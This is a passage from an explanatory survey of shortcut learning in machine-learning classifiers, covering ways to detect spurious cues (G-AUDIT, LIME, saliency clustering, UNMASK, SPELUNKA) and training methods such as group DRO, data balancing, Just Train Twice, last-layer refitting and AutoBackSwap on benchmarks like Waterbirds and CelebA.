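If testers suspect that a model relies on a particular cue and have recorded that cue for every test example, they can score the rare combinations separately, as researchers do with the Waterbirds dataset. A low score can wrongly suggest a shortcut, because a rare group may be harder to classify for some other reason, as X-rays of collapsed lungs without chest drains might be.

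Adding the cue to, or removing it from, the same input avoids this problem. Winkler's scale bars, DeGrave's swapped X-ray text and, more loosely, SpuriVerse's paired pictures all work this way. The edit itself can cause errors, as Xiao's cut-up photographs showed, so a careful tester also makes a similar edit that leaves the cue unchanged.

A model may rely on a cue even if removing that cue doesn't change its prediction. If either a hospital's metal token or its printed text is enough for a network to predict pneumonia, removing only the token leaves the prediction the same. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) found this in *Why Should I Trust You?* with decision trees that classified product reviews. A procedure that removed one word at a time missed many of the words the trees used, because removing a single word often had no effect.

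### Ranking the recorded attributes

Developers who don't know which cue matters may still have a list of candidates, such as the clinic, the camera and the patient's age. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, present G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration that ranks such attributes before anyone trains a model for the task. It measures two things:

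- *Utility* is how much the attribute reveals about the label.
- *Detectability* is how well a model can infer the attribute from the input itself.

An attribute is dangerous when it strongly predicts the label and is easy to detect in the input. A patient's file number might predict the diagnosis perfectly, but an image classifier can't use it if it leaves no trace in the image. These two properties closely resemble the predictivity and availability that Hermann and colleagues varied in their experiments.

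The researchers applied G-AUDIT to a public collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, labelled malignant or benign:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

An image's original height and width probably indicate which camera or clinic it came from. They remained detectable even after the researchers resized and cropped every image to the same resolution. Age has almost as much utility as the top three, but is much harder to detect from a picture of a mole. Skin colour is fairly detectable but doesn't help predict the label here, so a network is unlikely to use it as a shortcut. The network could still be less accurate for some skin colours than for others.

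The researchers added an artificial attribute and varied its utility to estimate how much damage a shortcut could do. When its utility matched that of the top three attributes, AUC fell by about 0.2 in the worst case.

The audit also covered medical notes in which a model has to recognise stigmatising language about patients. In two of the three tasks, clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex, so an audit limited to race and sex would have missed the strongest candidate for a shortcut. But all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, so a model that relies on specialty could still treat patients differently by sex or race.

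A high rank is only a hypothesis about what a model will do, but some evidence supports these hypotheses. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which describes an earlier version of the method for medical images, compared the rankings with the behaviour of hundreds of trained models and found that the method reliably identified nearly invisible artefacts. On intensive-care records, Drenkow and colleagues found correlations of 0.75 to 0.92 between G-AUDIT's detectability scores and how well they could recover the same attributes from a trained model. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as a missing temperature that appeared in the data as a negative number.

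Drenkow and colleagues' procedure, G-AUDIT, can rank only what somebody has recorded, and a radiologist had to record chest drains by hand. Their claim that it would automatically detect shortcuts like X-ray watermarks and chest drains, which researchers had found by hand, is therefore too strong.

The same gap affects an example from Mathias Unberath, one of the tool's developers, in The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026). A model learns from a cancer clinic's images, which often include rulers, and a general clinic's images, taken with a different camera. The audit might detect the difference in cameras from the size of the images, but it would miss the rulers unless somebody had recorded which images contained one.

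### Inspecting what drives an answer

Explanation methods don't need a list of candidates. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, estimates which parts of one input pushed a model towards its answer. For a photograph, it finds patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a simple formula to those outputs:

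output ≈ b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Here z₁ is 1 if the first patch is visible and 0 if it is grey, and the weight w₁ is that patch's estimated influence. LIME chooses the weights to minimise the sum of

(similarity of the copy to the original) × (model's output − formula's output)²

It also limits the number of patches in the formula, so that a person can take in the result.

Suppose a photograph has only two patches, the snow and the animal. The model gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 when both are visible, 0.8 with the snow alone, 0.2 with the animal alone and 0.1 with neither. The formula 0.1 + 0.7 × snow + 0.1 × animal fits all four outputs, so the answer depends mostly on the snow.

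LIME treats the model as a black box, so it works on any classifier. For text, it removes words instead of patches. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from those about atheism in a standard collection of newsgroup messages. The classifier got 94.0% of held-out posts right, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

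The researchers then removed many of these words by hand, retrained the classifier, and tested both versions on web pages about the two subjects:

| Classifier | Held-out posts | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Many unreliable words removed | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer who relied on the held-out test would have chosen the worse classifier. Online workers with no training in machine learning usually picked the better one after reading a few explanations of each. Other workers improved the original classifier by marking words to delete, without seeing the web pages. Three rounds took about 11 minutes in total.

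### The husky and the wolf

The better-known experiment in the same paper tested whether explanations help people notice a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

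Graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten predictions from a classifier that labeled photographs as wolves or huskies. Eight were correct, but the classifier mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky on snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

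| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly drew the students' attention to the snow, but nearly half had already thought of it, presumably helped by the two rare combinations among the ten photographs. No comparison group answered twice without seeing explanations, so some students may have changed their answers just because they were asked again. The students also didn't judge a sound classifier, so the result doesn't show whether LIME helps people tell good models from bad ones or just makes them more suspicious. The newsgroup experiment is better evidence of that, because the workers had to choose between two classifiers and performance on the web pages showed which was better.

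### Knowing where the evidence should be

Explanations are easier to judge when an expert knows where the right evidence lies. Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* (2026) describes a Case Western Reserve University study by Redad Mehdi and colleagues, published in *Communications Materials*. They trained two neural networks to estimate the proportions of two crystal phases in a titanium alloy from its X-ray diffraction pattern. Both networks had first learned from ordinary photographs, and one had also learned from simulated diffraction patterns. The researchers then fine-tuned both on the same 250 experimental patterns.

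Both networks were highly accurate on conventional tests. Robustness tests and attention maps, which mark the parts of the input a network relies on, showed that the network without the simulated patterns used background texture and pixel noise, while the other used the Bragg reflections, the bright features that the crystal structure produces.

Physics predicts where those reflections should appear, so if a map highlights something else, a specialist can take that as a warning, even without knowing what caused the noise. A dermatologist has a harder job, because a highlighted patch of skin might contain a real sign of disease, a trace left by the camera, or both.

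### Sorting many explanations, and their blind spots

A person can read only a few explanations, so they may miss a cue that occurs in a small share of the images. LIME therefore selects a varied set of examples for people to check. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin and colleagues made a saliency map for each image and automatically clustered the maps by similarity. Among the horse photographs, one cluster highlighted a copyright notice near the edge of the picture instead of the horse. The classifier had learned to recognise a photographer's mark, like the signature on the imaginary cow pictures.

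Clustering helped because the notice was visible and usually in the same place. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues tested explanation methods for cases where the user does not know which cue to look for. They planted cues in training data so that they knew what the models relied on. The methods were ineffective at revealing unsuspected cues, especially ones that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some also pointed to a cue the model did not use.

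Part of the problem is that a saliency map shows which region of an image affects the model's prediction, but not which property of that region. If it highlights the background, the model might be using the trees, their colour or the blur. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. Greying out patches can't explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because the tint covers the whole image. The compression traces that Stojnić and colleagues studied would be just as hard to find this way.

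### Software that proposes the cue

Researchers can also try to put the cue into words, for example by gathering a model's errors and looking for what they have in common. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier tool, Domino, that finds groups of images on which a classifier does badly and generates a description of each group. This approach requires a task with right answers and a model that makes enough mistakes to form a group.

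For text, *UNMASK* starts with the training examples instead of the errors. A language model reads batches of them without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short function that returns true or false for any example. The software discards patterns that don't predict a label, then checks the rest on separate data. In MultiNLI, for example, the word "never" multiplies the odds of a contradiction label by 2.86.

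The remaining steps check whether a trained classifier uses the pattern:

- The software finds examples that contain the pattern but have a different label, such as entailed sentences with "never". It tests whether the classifier wrongly answers "contradiction" more often for these than for examples without the pattern.
- If so, a language model rewrites some examples to remove the pattern without changing the relationship between the sentences. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. A fall in the classifier's probability for "contradiction" is then good evidence that it was using the pattern.

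The software confirmed nine of the ten tested patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar language model. RoBERTa did not use the contradiction cues that misled BERT, a difference that statistics about the dataset alone could not have revealed.

The software can miss cues that are hard to write as code, and its filters may remove others. One optional filter discards any pattern that appears in too many of a label's examples, assuming it is probably part of the label's definition. In the collection of 1,000 photographs, grass appears behind 95% of the cows, so a similar filter for images could discard grass, the cue that matters.

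SPELUNKA does a comparable job for image search and needs no labels at all. A captioning model describes every image in a collection, and a language model extracts the things the captions mention. The model under test then ranks the images for a query such as "person". For each thing mentioned, the software calculates

excess = share of the top-ranked images that mention it − share of all images that mention it

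In a collection of faces, one model's top results for "person" mentioned Asian women 18.7 percentage points more often than the collection as a whole, and smiling 12.3 points more often. Parent and colleagues checked 15 such associations on a second collection, and 14 went in the same direction, so most are probably not specific to the first collection.

The captions contain mistakes, but they don't necessarily reverse the result. If the captioner mentions a smile for 60% of smiling faces and 10% of the others, a true excess of 20 points will appear as (0.6 − 0.1) × 20 = 10 points. The proof assumes that the captioner is equally reliable on top-ranked and other images. Suppose 30% of faces are smiling in both groups, but the captioner notices 80% of smiles in the top results and 60% elsewhere. Smiling will then seem about 6 points more common in the top results, enough to pass the usual 5-point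 cut-off. Similar results with three captioners make this less of a concern.

A person still has to decide which associations are spurious. The excess alone doesn't show that the model responds to the smile rather than to something that accompanies it. Captions are also unlikely to mention a scanner's signature.

### Cues without exceptions

If a collection contains only 500 cows on grass and 500 camels on sand, a model that uses only the ground makes no mistakes on it, so Domino would find no errors to group. *UNMASK* would have the same problem with "nobody is", which had no exceptions in the inference data described earlier. Without examples that contain the phrase but have another label, the software could not run its first check on the classifier, so it would never reach the rewriting step that might expose the shortcut.

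A ranking by utility and detectability would flag the ground if somebody had recorded it. Knowing the ground supplies 0.71 of the one bit needed to name the animal in the original 1,000 photographs, and the full bit in these. But knowing whether the animal has a hump would also supply the full bit, and no calculation on these photographs can establish which one is the cue.

LIME might still highlight the grass, and an editor could paste a cow onto a beach to test the model. Both methods can expose the shortcut because people already know what makes an animal a cow. If a network diagnoses a disease from a faint texture that no radiologist has ever used, the texture could be a newly discovered sign of the disease or an artifact of the scanner.

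## Training methods that protect rare groups

Ordinary training does little to correct errors on rare combinations, because those errors barely affect the average loss. Once developers know about a shortcut, they can change the objective or the data so that these combinations count for more.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and Hashimoto adapted for large neural networks, judges a model by its worst group instead of its average:

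minimise over models f: the maximum over groups g of (expected loss of f on group g)

In practice, the expected loss is the average over the training examples in the group. The worst group can change from one moment to the next, so the algorithm gives every group a weight and adjusts the weights gradually. At each step, it:

1. takes an example and measures the model's loss on it
2. multiplies the weight of that example's group by e^(η × loss), where η is a small number, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1
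3. adjusts the model to reduce the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

Suppose η is 0.1 and two groups start with equal weights. If the loss stays at 2 in one group and 0.1 in the other, the first group has 6.7 times the weight of the second after ten updates each. The method adds less than 5% to the training time. The developer has to know the group of every training example, but can run the finished model without that information.

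The next table shows worst-group accuracy on new data, with the result of ordinary training in brackets.

| Settings | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.9% (60.0%) | 41.1% (41.1%) | 66.4% (65.7%) |
| Strong weight penalty | 84.6% (21.3%) | 86.7% (37.8%) | |
| Early stopping | 86.0% (6.7%) | 88.3% (25.0%) | 77.7% (66.0%) |

With standard settings, group DRO brought almost no improvement on CelebA and MultiNLI because the networks fitted nearly every training example. When the loss is close to zero in every group, the maximum is too, so changing the group weights has little effect. This doesn't explain the 17-point gain on Waterbirds, where the weights may have influenced the network earlier in training, before it had fitted nearly every example.

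A strong weight penalty or an early stop prevents the network from fitting every example, so it has to get some wrong. With the strong penalty, ordinary training got only 35.7% of the worst group's training images right on Waterbirds, while group DRO got 97.5%. (A stronger penalty did not help on MultiNLI.)

Even then, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and Hashimoto therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives more weight to the small group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

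After a wider search over settings, the best results were:

| | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 63.7% | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 47.8% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 66.4% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

A small drop in average accuracy under group DRO can mean more additional mistakes than there are rare examples. Among 1,000 birds in the same proportions as the training set, a model trained the ordinary way makes 30 mistakes and one trained with group DRO makes 65. About 12 of these birds are waterbirds on land, and the group DRO model gets roughly three more of them right. That trade-off is poor for sorting holiday photographs, but it could be worthwhile if the rare group were patients with an untreated collapsed lung.

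### Balancing the groups

A simpler method gives every group the same total weight and keeps those weights fixed during training. In Sagawa and Hashimoto's experiments, its worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, not far behind group DRO. On MultiNLI it was 64.8%, slightly worse than ordinary training.

Sometimes no fixed set of group weights selects the model with the lowest worst-group loss. Suppose there are two groups and three possible models. One model has losses of 0 and 1 on the two groups, another has 1 and 0, and the third has 0.6 on both. The third has the lowest maximum loss, but minimizing a weighted average never selects it, because one of the other two always averages 0.5 or less. Sagawa and Hashimoto use a similar example to show that group DRO and weighting can differ. They prove that suitable weights do exist when the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped)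 function of the model's parameters.

Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, also tried throwing data away until every group was as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds, this leaves 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 training images. They added a fourth dataset, CivilComments, in which a model has to recognise toxic online comments and the cue is the mention of a demographic group. The worst-group accuracies were:

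| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Labels given equal weight | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Groups given equal weight | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Groups cut to equal size | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Cutting the groups to equal size did about as well as group DRO except on MultiNLI, and each pass through the data took about an eighth of the time. Without early stopping or a strong weight penalty, it lost only 1.5 points on average, compared with 12 for equal weighting and 10.3 for group DRO. Deleting examples removes their influence completely, whereas example weights stop mattering once the network fits every example.

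MultiNLI is different because only 7% of its hypotheses contain one of the negation words. Discarding examples until all groups are the same size would leave 9,126 of the 206,175 training examples. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that losing so much data cancels the benefit of removing the negation cue, which is fairly mild.

Surprisingly, ordinary training reaches 85.5% on Waterbirds in the table, compared with the 63.7% that Sagawa and Hashimoto had reported. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. This search uses group labels even when the training method does not. When they chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, every method got worse, losing between 10.4 and 24.4 points averaged over the four datasets. Group DRO fell from 80.5% to 65.6%. A developer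 who can get only a few group labels should therefore probably use them for the validation set.

### Just Train Twice

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use a first network's mistakes to find the rare combinations, so they don't need to label groups in the training set. They train this network in the ordinary way, but only briefly, and list the training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second network on all the data, repeating the listed examples many times.

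On Waterbirds, the list included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Waterbirds on land made up 19.1% of the list, compared with 1.2% of the training set. More than half of the list was waterbirds on water, which the first network probably missed because waterbirds are the less common class. Removing waterbirds on water from the list lowered the final worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. But replacing every listed image with a random one from the same group changed the accuracy by only 0.7 points. The method therefore seems to work by roughly rebalancing the groups, with little depending on which images it finds.

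Just Train Twice closed an average of 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO on the same four datasets. On CelebA, it reached 81.1%, compared with 47.2% for ordinary training and 88.9% for group DRO. However, its advantage over ordinary training nearly disappeared when Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tuned ordinary training just as thoroughly. Their averages were 74.1% for Just Train Twice and 73.5% for ordinary training.

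The method also depends on group labels in the validation set. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. One important setting is how long to train the first network, because if it trains for too long, it memorises the exceptions and the list is nearly empty. The method needs few labels, though. For Waterbirds, 119 validation images were enough, but with half as many, worst-group accuracy fell to 76.0%.

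Wrong labels in the training data are a more serious problem. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* that a mislabelled example also tends to have a high loss, so methods of this kind emphasise it too. Suppose that 5% of the labels are wrong in every group of the 1,000 cow and camel photographs, and that the first network uses only the ground. Its list then contains about 47 correctly labelled rare combinations and about 47 mislabelled common ones. Half of the listed photographs with grass show camels, and the other half show cows labelled "camel". The animal therefore does not help predict the labels in the list, so repeating these photographs teaches the second network very little about animals.

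Jo and colleagues' method, POTER, gives more weight to training images that fit a reference set well, instead of using a model's mistakes to choose the weights. It builds the reference set from validation images with known groups, giving extra weight to the rare groups. It compares training images with reference images of the same class, using a network's internal representation of each image. Mislabelled images usually fit badly and so get less weight. Jo and colleagues report much better results than earlier methods on data with wrong labels, including when the errors are concentrated in the rare groups. But the validation set needs correct class labels as well as group labels.

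### Refitting the last layer

The earlier layers of a network turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer weights and adds these to reach an answer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that ordinary training usually learns the intended feature but gives it too little weight at the end. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of usual pairings, then tested them on the usual composites and on the same birds against plain grey. The worst-group accuracies were:

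| Usual pairings in training | Original backgrounds | Plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The last network was trained without any rare combinations and did badly on them, but it recognised birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as the other two did. Some of this ability may come from earlier training on ImageNet, which all three networks had.

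Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on images with a digit in the top half and a garment or vehicle in the bottom half, similar to those Shah and colleagues had used to demonstrate simplicity bias. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks had 0% accuracy on images where it did not, but a simple classifier fitted to the networks' features could still identify the garments accurately. For vehicles, this worked well only if the digit did not match the label in some training images, though 1% of them was enough. Gradient starvation may therefore weaken the intended feature more often than it prevents the network from learning it.

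If a model has already learned the features it needs, only its last layer has to change. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new one to validation examples with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy reached 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 74.7% on MultiNLI, close to group DRO's results on all three. Average accuracy fell by 3.9, 4.0 and 0.7 points, respectively. Refitting takes minutes and has only one setting to tune.

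The method was less effective at reducing reliance on texture. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ImageNet network on stylised images, the share of its decisions based on shape rather than texture rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. A network trained entirely on such images reached 81.4%.

### The objection from skin lesions

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in their training data had coloured patches stuck to the skin nearby, but none of the malignant ones did. The researchers digitally added patches to some malignant images to create the missing group for validation and testing.

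| Group | Ordinary training | Last layer refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that accuracy on the worst group rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst before refitting. After refitting, the worst group was benign lesions without a patch, at 77.7%. For lesions without a patch, the average of the benign and malignant accuracies rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. Most of the apparent improvement on these lesions could therefore come from classifying more of them as malignant, which is expected when the training data change from 88% benign to balanced.

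Le and colleagues also examined which parts of an image activated individual features. Some features responded only to the lesion or only to the patch, and refitting the last layer can weight these separately. Others responded to the lesion when there was no patch but to the patch when there was one. Refitting can change the weight of such a feature, but it can't remove the response to the patch while keeping the response to the lesion. They conclude that the refitted network may still use the patch, though they warn that the activation maps may be inaccurate and that their findings may not apply to other data.

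The table also shows that adding a patch to malignant lesions hardly changed the original network's accuracy, which is odd if the network treated patches as a sign of a benign lesion. After refitting, it did far better on lesions with patches than on those without. Refitting may have replaced one shortcut with another by training the network to distinguish the digitally added patches, which appeared only on malignant lesions, from the real ones, which appeared only on benign lesions.

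### Swapping the backgrounds

All the methods so far need examples of the rare combinations. Roder and Schweighofer instead make them, with a method called AutoBackSwap:

1. People mark which squares of a coarse grid contain the bird in 287 Waterbirds images.
2. A small network learns from these to find the bird in every training image.
3. An image generator fills the hole that the bird leaves in each background.
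4. Training pastes each bird, slightly resized, moved or rotated, onto a randomly chosen background.

Random backgrounds contain no information about the bird. They are safer than a cue that always points to the wrong answer, because a model can learn to use that cue in reverse. This may have happened during the fine-tuning on SpuriVerse.

When the training data contained no rare combinations, AutoBackSwap reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.2%. Ordinary training reached 33.4%, group DRO 27.6% and last-layer refitting 15.1%. An earlier method that needs the exact outline of every bird reached 79.1%. On Spurious Vehicles, AutoBackSwap scored 87.2% and group DRO scored 4.8%.

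The quality of the filling hardly matters, since filling the hole with the image's average colour lowered performance by only about 2 points. Marking too little of each bird lowered it much more, presumably because parts of the bird stayed in the background and still indicated the label.

Waterbirds is an unusually favourable test because its makers also pasted birds onto backgrounds, so the method could help less with natural photographs. The method is limited to cues that a developer can cut out of the picture. It would not help with a scanner's processing, which affects every pixel, or with the texture of an elephant's skin.

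### Choosing a training subset

Developers sometimes train on part of a dataset to save time, and their choice changes the mix of groups. Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, compared ways of choosing a tenth of Waterbirds, or about 480 images:

| Subset | Share of rare combinations | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.0% | 52.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 18.8% | 68.6% |
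| Random, with the same group sizes as their method | 18.8% | 63.7% |
| Difficult images, same group sizes | 18.8% | 52.2% |
| Easy images, same group sizes | 18.8% | 64.0% |

Matching the group proportions alone raised worst-group accuracy from 52.3% to 63.7%, about 70% of the improvement from the paper's method. But matching the proportions isn't always enough, since difficult images in the same proportions gave no improvement.

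The method itself picks images without using group labels. Software breaks each image down into visual concepts, such as a beak or a branch, and the method favours images whose concepts are still scarce in the subset. It scores a subset by summing log(1 + amount of the concept) over all concepts, so the first clear example of a concept adds 0.69 to the score and the hundredth adds 0.01. A second term favours images that resemble others, which avoids filling the subset with oddities.

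Selection saved computing time but did not improve on the full dataset, which gave 80.1%. Group labels also seem to help more than clever selection. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues reached 89.1% with only 224 images split equally among the groups, although they also chose their settings by worst-group accuracy.

### Discovering groups during training

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that builds the search for groups into the network. After a first round of training, the method divides each class into an "easy" branch of images the network classified correctly and a "hard" branch of images it misclassified. It then trains the network to predict the branch as well as the class, and can divide the branches again in later rounds. The finished model therefore also indicates whether a new image resembles the hard cases.

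They calculate how many of the first round's mistakes should be rare combinations. If 5% of the images are rare and the network follows the background 98% of the time, the share is

(0.05 × 0.98) / (0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 72%

This is probably optimistic for Waterbirds, because rare combinations made up only about 46% of the list in Liu and colleagues' experiment. In Garg and colleagues' experiments, the hard branches captured 82% of the landbirds on water and 73% of the blond men in CelebA, but only 47% of the benign skin lesions without patches. Garg and colleagues report worst-group accuracy that matches or approaches the best of eight other methods.

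### What each method must be told

It is easy to underestimate the need for group labels, because researchers who say a method works without them often mean only that the training data doesn't need them. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote in 2022 that virtually all methods used group labels to tune their settings.

| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels in validation |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Yes | Yes, for tuning |
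| Balanced groups | Yes | Yes, for tuning |
| Just Train Twice | No | Yes, for tuning |
| Last-layer refitting | No | Yes, for fitting and tuning |
| POTER | No | Yes, to build the reference set |
| AutoBackSwap | No | No, but it needs some marked images |
| Zhang and colleagues' selection | No | Used to set one parameter |
| Garg and colleagues' branches | No | Not for choosing the number of rounds |

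Of the three 2026 methods at the bottom of the table, AutoBackSwap has the strongest result on Waterbirds. Roder and Schweighofer used plain validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, for their own method and nearly all the others. This requires no group labels, but the developer still has to know that the background is the problem.

Zhang and colleagues chose the strength of their second term by its effect on worst-group accuracy in Waterbirds, so their result depends partly on group labels. The same value also worked best on a bird species dataset with no group labels, so a developer might have found it without them.

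Garg and colleagues decide how many times to divide the branches based on the lowest accuracy among the groups that the method itself has found. They report that this figure closely follows the true worst-group accuracy on their benchmarks. A developer also has to choose the learning rate, the weight penalty and the length of training, and these choices made a large difference to every method that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tested.

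### Missing combinations and unnamed cues

Group DRO and reweighting can't help a group with no examples, because there is no loss to minimise or weight. A balanced set for refitting the last layer can't include the missing groups either. The two usual groups alone give no basis for favouring the bird over the background, which explains how refitting could score 15.1% in Roder and Schweighofer's experiment even though Kirichenko and colleagues had found good bird features in a network trained on similar data.

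Methods that learn from a first network's mistakes also fail here, because that network makes hardly any. AutoBackSwap avoids the problem only because someone has marked where the birds are in the images.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners have to know about a spurious correlation before they can define the groups for the validation set. Additional experiments by Sagawa and Hashimoto suggest that group DRO can still do well when the groups are somewhat wrong. But the groups still have to separate the examples where the shortcut works from those where it fails.

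A developer who knows only about the ground might balance the four groups of animal and ground perfectly, but the photographer's signature would still appear on every cow picture and no camel picture. A model that relies on the signature would then score 100% in all four groups, so group DRO would not correct it.
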